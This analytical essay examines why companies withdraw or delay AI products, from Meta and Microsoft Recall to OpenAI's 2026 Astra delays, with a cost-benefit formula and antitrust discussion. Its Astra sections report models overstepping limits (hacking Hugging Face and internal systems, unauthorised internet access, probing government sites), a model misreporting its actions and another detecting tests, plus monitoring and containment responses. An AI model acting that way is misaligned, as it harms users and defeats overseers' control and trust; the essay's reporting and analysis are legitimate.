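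The feature may still have done lasting harm in three days. The Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel warned in *Meta використовує ваші фото з Instagram для навчання ШІ*, a guide to the setting, that opting out wouldn't delete images strangers had already made. A short trial with volunteers would have exposed the same objection before other people's photos were at risk. Other companies have made similar withdrawals. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day.

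### Recall comes back safer but still unpopular

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen so that people can search for something they saw earlier. Security experts warned that an intruder who got into those pictures could read private messages and bank details. On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, add encryption, and require users to prove their identity before opening the pictures. Six days later it delayed the launch.

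Kundu's *Microsoft is backing away from putting Copilot everywhere in Windows 11* recounts that Microsoft released Recall in April 2025 after saying it had addressed the privacy concerns. The company had made real repairs to the faults that experts had described. But in January 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft reportedly admits Windows 11 went off track, cuts back Copilot* reported that people inside Microsoft thought Recall hadn't met expectations. The outlet also reported that the company was considering reworking Recall and perhaps renaming it, though it advised readers to treat this with caution.

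Encryption can make a product safer without making people want it. Recall's first version may also have given it a bad reputation that later fixes couldn't change. If so, Microsoft would have done better to show the design to outside security experts before announcing Recall.

The outcry over Recall also affected features that people hadn't complained about. Killian's *Windows 11 Pulls Back Copilot Features As Microsoft Rethinks AI Strategy* cites a journalist's sources, who said that Microsoft put several other AI features on hold when it delayed Recall. One would have added suggestions from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to Windows notifications. Kundu reports that Microsoft later scrapped it because of the reaction to Recall. Users may not miss the feature, but nobody examined whether the objections to Recall applied to it.

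### Amazon and Apple wait without a way back

Rekognition is Amazon's software for analysing images, including faces. From 2018, civil liberties groups asked Amazon to stop selling it to police. They feared that false matches would lead to wrongful arrests and that accurate ones would let police follow people everywhere. Amazon resisted until June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It then suspended police use for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules.

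When the protests made the issue urgent, campaigners already had figures to support decisions like this one. An audit called Gender Shades had measured how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition systems varied with people's race and gender. Johnson and colleagues note that many organisations cited it when they stopped selling or using the technology.

Amazon set a time limit on its suspension but no conditions for lifting it. The company was waiting for a law that only Congress could pass, and Congress didn't pass one. Better software wouldn't have ended the suspension either, because many critics feared surveillance, which more accurate facial recognition would make more effective.

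In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to Apple's online storage. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to search for other things, such as political material. About four weeks later, Apple delayed the plan, saying it would take time to listen and make improvements. It cancelled the plan in December 2022.

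Apple could promise to refuse such orders, but no test could establish what a future government would demand or whether Apple would be able to refuse. The critics therefore had a reasonable case even if the scanning worked perfectly. But cancelling the plan also harmed children whose abuse the scanning might have revealed, and they couldn't take part in the debate. A full account of the decision includes that harm as well as the privacy of iPhone owners.

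### A four-day reversal and a slower one

Britain cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated their students' grades, and an algorithm adjusted them, partly to fit each school's past results. A strong student at a school with a weak record could therefore get a lower grade. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and four days after A-level results came out in England, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' estimates.

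The government could act quickly and undo most of the damage because it already had teachers' estimated grades to use instead. Johnson and colleagues describe this as one of the few cases in which the owner reversed decisions that an algorithm had already made. Switching to the estimates also had drawbacks, since they were generally higher and some universities suddenly had more qualified applicants than places.

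The harm from Grok was more serious, and the response was weaker. In January 2026, people were using the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, which reduced how many people could misuse the tool but didn't correct the fault. It later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations.

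Of the six products, this one had the strongest case for an immediate pause. The victims were bystanders, the harm was already happening and nobody could recall the images once they had spread. xAI could have switched off the editing of real people's photos on the first day and restored it when the safeguards worked.

### Better, later or somewhere else

Microsoft's Recall is the only one of the six products that clearly returned after a pause, and it had improved. Amazon said its pause would allow time for rules, which never came. Apple said it would use its delay to make improvements, but it then cancelled the product. None of the three companies appears to have published criteria for ending its delay. Without such criteria, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft needed ten months to repair Recall or could have done it in four.

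The larger collections of cases include other products that companies changed rather than withdrew. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After independent investigators found flaws in the model, Epic rebuilt it with different data and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the facial analysis that critics had complained about and kept the rest of the product.

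Withdrawn systems sometimes continue elsewhere or resume later. Chappidi and Singh note that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, kept contracts with dozens of American cities after others had dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Another firm bought its technology in 2023 and, according to Johnson and colleagues, still maintained versions of it.

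A change of name can also make the same kind of product less controversial. Microsoft added AI tools to the Settings app and File Explorer without calling them Copilot, which Kundu thinks helped it avoid more protests. Those tools also lacked some of the abilities to act for the user that Microsoft had shown in 2024, so the name was not the only change. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's big week* that by September 2026 Microsoft was also retiring the name "Copilot+ PC", but that Copilot itself had become more important to the company.

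A company may bring back a withdrawn product in good faith, and if it has repaired the product, people should be able to use it. Critics have more reason to complain when the product comes back unchanged under a new name, because they have to discover it again. A company could prevent this by saying, when it announces the withdrawal, whether it will keep the underlying model, who else still uses that model and what would have to change before it sold the product again.

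### Features and flagship models

Meta gave up very little when it removed the tagging feature. It kept Muse Image and its plans to bring the model to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. On 9 July, while Instagram users were still angry, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had released a preview of Muse Spark 1.1, a new version of the model behind its AI assistant. The three-day retreat is therefore weak evidence that Meta would withhold a major model because people disliked it.

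Major models are hard to withdraw partly because other products depend on them. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm built into a larger system. When courts ruled against the software that American states used to allocate home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess patients. A company that switched off its main language model would disable its own apps and the software its customers had built on it. Even when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users attached to the old one protested.

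A company's response to public pressure also depends on how much revenue the product brings in. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a month, with 0.5% coming from an unpopular feature and 60% from its flagship model. Switching off the feature for two months would cost $20 million, while switching off the flagship would cost $2.4 billion. If doing so would stop angry customers from cancelling $50 million worth of subscriptions, the company would come out $30 million ahead by switching off the feature but lose $2.35 billion by switching off the flagship. The objectors could be equally numerous and equally right in both cases. A quick withdrawal is therefore better evidence of how little the product was worth to the company than of how good the objections were.

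People can also say what is wrong with a feature more easily than with a flagship model. If they object to their faces being put in pictures without permission, engineers know exactly what to change. Many objections to a flagship model are about lost jobs, or about the company building such models at all, and the company can't resolve these by changing a setting. It may instead offer to remove a smaller feature that few people complained about.

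Before a launch, a company can hold back even a flagship without disrupting customers, as OpenAI did with its Astra models in 2026.

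## OpenAI's delays to its Astra models in 2026

OpenAI delayed its Astra models twice in 2026, while politicians, researchers and its own staff were warning about AI. GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after the company announced the first delay. The second delay, in late September, kept GPT-6.1 Astra from reaching the public. OpenAI explained both decisions in enough detail to test how well public concern explains them.

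### The August pause

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra, then still in development, wasn't involved. But WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, and that some of those agents were from Astra's model family.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking capabilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had also told the Trump administration it planned to delay the release.

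On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The post attributed this wider slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article adds that the company had already committed, in its Preparedness Framework, to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

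Members of Congress were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. But the August pause can be explained without public concern, since OpenAI was following a rule it had written in advance.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI published some of the test results, including those from a test in which models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never attempted one.

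OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president said the model might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Scott, in *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra, then locked out paying users*, criticised the launch for shutting out paying customers, but the article is a single, partly machine-written news brief, so it is weak evidence of how many people minded.

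### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives", and the posts drew more than 170 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting other senators to a private briefing on AI's dangers. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace.

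Coxon's posts also encouraged people inside the companies. A New York Times article in The Irish Times reports that some AI workers urged their executives to pause development. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

Later that month the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. The site had spoken to two people familiar with the arrangement and seen an email dated 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That same day a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told The Washington Post he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it,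 though he had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

The email is from the day after the posts, so it doesn't contradict what Coxon told the Post. It is much harder to reconcile with his answer on Fox. RedState, a conservative site, also says the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's publicity. If that is right, the firm probably knew the publicity was coming.

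None of this makes Coxon's warning false, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that Pirate Wires didn't show he had invented anything. But the 170 million views came partly from an organised campaign, at least after the first day. The campaign doesn't seem to have changed many minds. In Quinnipiac's polls, Americans were no more likely to expect harm from AI in late September than in March.

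### The September halt

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have and consulted another company's chatbot. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that, under the safeguards from August, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The August rules required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed and staff were confused about what had happened.

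OpenAI announced a second training halt on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Despite this timing, the halt seems not to have been a response to bad publicity from the disclosure. Exame reports that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, before the disclosure.

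OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was a poor test for ending the pause, because nobody outside the company could check how confident it was. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't publish its account of the restart until 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had decided to train its most capable models without internet access.

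### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement to journalists that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

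GPT-6.1 did write better than GPT-6 Astra and gave up less easily on difficult jobs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. If you ask a model to find you a cheap flight, for example, one that gives up easily stops at the first website that won't load, while one that is too persistent might buy the ticket with your saved card and then tell you that it only compared prices.

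Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. The Associated Press (2026) wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described a delay in its headline. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* treated the decision as final. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) used both "scrapped" and "held back".

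Jain doesn't use either word in the remarks these outlets quote. OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company needed more time to meet its standards, which sounds like a delay. In practice, OpenAI cancelled one version and delayed the upgrade. Engadget reports that the company planned to reuse the same base model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so users waited 17 to 47 extra days for a better Astra.

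OpenAI held back only GPT-6.1 Astra, the larger of its two GPT-6.1 models. It released the smaller one, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference on 29 September, according to *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* on the Turkish site Webtekno. ITPro reports that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing Astra internally.

### What had changed by November

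OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by announcing better slides, cleaner code and lower prices. The safety results are in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened the containment it uses in training and testing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's guide for developers, the new model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This behaviour would help with one of the two faults Jain described.

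The results on honest reporting are less reassuring. GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. But the results summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1, the version it had rejected. Mowshowitz is also wary of the similar scores, because GPT-6.2 showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

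### Did the tests alone decide?

Nobody polled the public about GPT-6.1 Astra, and people outside OpenAI had little chance to learn of its faults before the company announced them, so there was no mass public concern about this model. But people were widely worried about AI in general, and there was pressure from politicians, safety researchers and OpenAI's own staff.

The simplest explanation is that the model failed its tests and this pressure had no effect. Jain named specific faults, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in the same week. The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra a month after the Ipsos poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society. If general alarm were enough to stop a release, it should have stopped those two models too. RedState took this view at the time, describing GPT-6.1 as a case in which OpenAI's own standard worked.

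A developer can't use a test to decide whether to release a model until someone chooses a pass mark. OpenAI had a published threshold to cite in August, but in September Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" without giving the score that GPT-6.1 needed.

It's also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed. OpenAI had judged it safe enough to release and called it its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best behaved as intended. But on the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. The institute and OpenAI may have tested different things.

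### Did pressure raise the standard?

Public pressure could have affected the decision by making OpenAI stricter about test results. OpenAI hasn't given the real numbers, but suppose GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority in 4% of test tasks and the limit was 3%. If the limit had been 3% since the summer, the model would have failed without any public pressure. If OpenAI had lowered the limit from 5% after Coxon's posts, the model would have failed because of the pressure, although the company could still truthfully say that the model had failed a test.

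The dates fit this explanation. Between the release of GPT-6 on 3 September and the decision on GPT-6.1, Coxon resigned, staff asked for a pause and Altman publicly backed a slowdown. On 22 September, six days before the decision, OpenAI also added GPT-6 Astra's results on updated versions of its alignment tests, according to the change log in the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). Updating the tests may have been routine, because developers often replace tests that have become too easy.

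Even if OpenAI did raise its standard, public opinion may not have been the reason. One of the company's models had just gone online without permission, and a careful developer would become stricter about unauthorised actions after that, even if the incident had stayed secret. Similarly, an employee who asks for a pause because of what she has seen at work gives her managers evidence as well as putting pressure on them.

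### Did the announcement serve OpenAI's reputation?

OpenAI had several reasons to want to look careful when it made the announcement on 28 September, a day before a White House event on AI and the company's own developer conference. More than 15 states were investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models. By November, the company was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

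Holding back the model may not have hurt OpenAI much either, if the company could replace it quickly. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in September, argued that OpenAI could do most of the training for a model like GPT-6.1 within a week. Some journalists were already suspicious of OpenAI's warnings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* called the timing of one warning "a little suspect" because it came when cheaper rivals were putting pressure on the company.

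However, OpenAI was unlikely to impress customers by telling them that its newest model misleads people, especially the day before a conference for developers. It also went several weeks without an upgrade to its best model while competing with Anthropic. Reputation better explains why OpenAI publicised the decision than why it made it. OpenAI could have dropped the unreleased version without telling anyone, but it chose to have its head of safety systems discuss it with The Wall Street Journal.

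The faults Jain described best explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and not GPT-6.1 Sol. Pressure may well have made the company stricter, but the evidence for that is mostly timing.

### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI probably has documents that would show which explanation is right:

- **Dated pass marks.** If the limits for unauthorised actions and dishonest reports were the same in August as on 28 September, outside pressure didn't raise them.
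- **Scores for all three models on the same tests.** OpenAI has already published GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated tests, so it could add those for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. If GPT-6 also fell short of the September standard, OpenAI had probably raised it. If GPT-6.2 fell short, OpenAI had lowered it again.
- **The reason for changing the tests.** Staff may have started the update long before Coxon's posts.
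- **The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the chief executive's decision.** Either might mention Congress, the press or employees' demands.
- **Messages to and from the communications team.** If its staff were drafting an announcement before the testers had finished, the reputational explanation would become much more likely.

OpenAI could publish most of these without revealing how its models work. State investigators and Florida's lawyers may be able to demand some of them. For now, outsiders depend on AI developers to investigate themselves thoroughly and report the results honestly. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research made this complaint to NPR about rogue agents.

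## What a delay costs and whether rivals fill the gap

Customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for a better Astra after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. Users go without the improvements during a wait like that, and some may take their work to another company. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the feared fault is, how much harm the delay would prevent and what users do in the meantime.

### An illustrative formula

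A delay pays if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

*p × f × H > (1 − s) × B × T + s × D × T*

- *p* is the chance that the concern points to a real fault.
- *f* is the share of the harm that a delay would prevent.
- *H* is the harm if the company releases the system without fixing it.
- *T* is the length of the delay in months.
- *B* is the benefit that all the users together would get each month.
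- *s* is the share of users who move to rivals.
- *D* is the extra harm each month if all the users moved to rivals' products.

Suppose a company is considering a three-month delay to a legal advice model. The model has a 20% chance of a serious fault that would do $100 million of harm, and the delay would prevent half of that harm. On average, the delay prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million of harm. The model would be worth $2 million a month to its users. During the delay, half of them move to rivals, whose products would do an extra $1 million of harm a month if everyone moved. Over the three months, the half who wait lose $3 million, and the rivals' products do $1.5 million of extra harm. The delay costs $4.5 million in total, so the company should wait. If the other numbers stay the same, it should wait whenever the chance of a fault is above 9%.

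These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the answer:

| Change | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $4.5 million | Wait |
| The chance of a fault is 5% | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | Release |
| Engineers could fix the fault in service, limiting the harm to $20 million | $2 million | $4.5 million | Release |
| The delay lasts eight months | $10 million | $12 million | Release |
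| Rivals' products would do $6 million of extra harm a month | $10 million | $12 million | Release |

The formula also treats *f* as fixed, although testers usually find the most obvious faults first. Suppose one month of testing would prevent 30% of the harm, two months 45% and three months 50%. On average, the first month would prevent $6 million of harm, the second another $3 million and the third only $1 million. Each month costs $1.5 million, which is more than the harm the third month would prevent, so the company should release the model after two months, even though a three-month delay is better than none.

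### Numbers that nobody has

Public concern affects the decision mainly by changing the company's estimate of *p*, the chance that the fault exists. A poll can't measure *p*, because 60% of people fearing a fault doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that it exists. A good test can change the estimate much more than a poll can.

The size of the harm is often even less certain. If the feared fault would cause $10 billion of damage instead of $100 million, waiting is worthwhile even if the chance of the fault is only about one in 1,100. People can therefore justify almost any delay, or none at all, depending on how much harm they assume.

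A company knows its revenue, but revenue can understate what users gain. A tenant might pay $20 for advice that prevents an eviction. To estimate *D*, the company would have to test its rivals' products. It has a motive to exaggerate their danger, because a high *D* favours release, so an outside assessor would be a better judge. Even the estimate of *T* can be wrong. Japan's halt to recommending the HPV vaccine was supposed to be temporary but lasted almost nine years.

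The formula gives no value to being consulted. People who want a say in a release may gain from a delay even if the review finds nothing wrong, but there is no agreed way to value that gain. The formula also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them, an approach Hansson rejects.

### When diversion is a reason to release

Developers often argue that if a careful company holds a product back, its users will go to a less careful one. The formula shows when this diversion counts against a delay. In the example, users would lose $6 million over three months if no one could switch, but if everyone switched, the rivals' products would do only $3 million of extra harm. Diversion lowers the cost of the delay here because people who switch still get legal advice.

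Diversion makes a delay worse only when *D* is greater than *B*, meaning that the rivals' products do more extra harm than the good users get from having a product at all. That could be true of a companion app with no protections for children, but it is less likely for a tool that summarises leases.

The rival's product may be less useful, in which case people who switch lose part of the benefit. It may also have the same fault that people feared, in which case the delay would prevent less harm. If *f* fell to 0.2 for this reason, the delay would prevent only $4 million of harm and would no longer be worth its cost.

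Losing customers hurts the company even if they move to a safer product. That gives its shareholders good reason to dislike the delay, but it doesn't show that the public would be worse off.

### How close the rivals are

Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind them, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Most users of an ordinary chatbot could therefore find a replacement quickly.

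Many people already use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, ranks the models by how much text they produce. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that seven of the top ten in September were open-weight Chinese models. These are often cheaper than the leading Western models. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the ranking probably overstates how readily an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber would leave.

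Whether rivals would fill the gap matters most when people fear a new ability. If a model can break into computers in a way that no rival will match for six months, a three-month delay keeps that ability from the public for three months. The delay prevents much less if an open-weight model already has the ability. A company that says its rivals would fill the gap should therefore have to name the product.

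### What happened when companies held models back in 2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, its customers had new alternatives. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. These dates don't show whether customers switched. OpenAI still sold GPT-6 Astra, so its customers missed only an upgrade. Anthropic isn't obviously less careful than OpenAI, so any switching may have done little or no extra harm.

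Anthropic delayed its Mythos model for longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was defending his company's record, and outsiders can't check the estimate. But the delay didn't ruin Anthropic. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. It might have been further ahead without the delay.

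Government export controls created the best natural test of diversion. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with them. People lost products they were already using, which gave them a much stronger reason to switch than a late upgrade would. Anthropic's usage records should show how many customers left and how many came back. If it published those figures, other companies could estimate *s* from data instead of guessing.

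### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each does better individually by refusing. Two companies might both prefer that each spend three more months on safety. But each can take customers by releasing if the other waits, and would lose customers by waiting if the other releases, so both release.

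On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help them out of this position. They wanted the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

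A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. A day later the total had reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories build AI, so their views aren't evidence of mass public concern, but they are better evidence that people inside the companies feel "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

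A company can slow down alone despite that pressure. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic later delayed its next training run by six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Both delays were short, so they don't show that a company could withstand stopping for a year.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

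1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

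Amodei wanted companies to keep training models, but more slowly. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. In terms of the formula, *f* was close to zero. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. Likewise, a company that delays a single product without doing anything to find or fix the fault loses time without making the product safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) shortly before Amodei's essay appeared that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls and should use the extra time to build them. He also wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable, instead of each company deciding for itself when to stop.

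On the same day, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and he too promised to bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears "made up" and saw no need to slow down. Nvidia profits enormously from AI's growth, so Huang has an interest in the answer, but so do executives whose companies would benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Huang still signed the White House accord of 29 September, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called its controls and audits a "significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord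 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop or release models, but its signatories agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, which could eventually make a rival's product less dangerous for users who switch to it.

Chinese officials called the warnings "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* described the proposed slowdown as a way to contain China. An agreement among American companies would therefore leave Chinese open-weight models available to anyone who didn't want to wait.

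### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition unreasonably. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says courts could treat a joint slowdown in two ways. If they saw it as a plain agreement to restrict output, it would be automatically illegal, and a safety argument probably wouldn't change that. If they saw it as part of a legitimate collaboration, they would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public.

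The firm thinks companies would be safer if they shared safety research but each set its own timetable. A law on joint research gives them only partial protection. Other lawyers are more optimistic. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express'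 *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on no internal documents and doesn't claim that the safety fears are fake. A court would still have to decide whether publicly agreeing with an essay amounts to a contract between rivals.

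The plaintiffs say that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and the formula supports part of their argument. If every company delayed its legal advice model, nobody could switch, and the cost to users would rise from $4.5 million to $6 million. Each company, however, would lose less from the delay because it would keep its customers. This is why some critics, as in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, suspect that a slowdown would mainly protect large companies. A joint delay could still be worthwhile, because the $6 million cost in the example is less than the $10 million of harm prevented. If the rivals' models shared the fault, the delay would prevent even more harm.

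None of this stops a company from delaying its own product. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. A developer facing mass public concern therefore can't cite antitrust law as a reason to release a model it could lawfully hold back alone.

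### A late product and a lost research lead

In November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also announced that it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

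When a company delays a product, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep working and may use the withheld model. If it delays training instead, customers notice nothing at first, but the next generation of models may arrive later. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of the six-to-12-month gap that Amodei describes between American and Chinese models. One delay of that length wouldn't close the gap, but several might.

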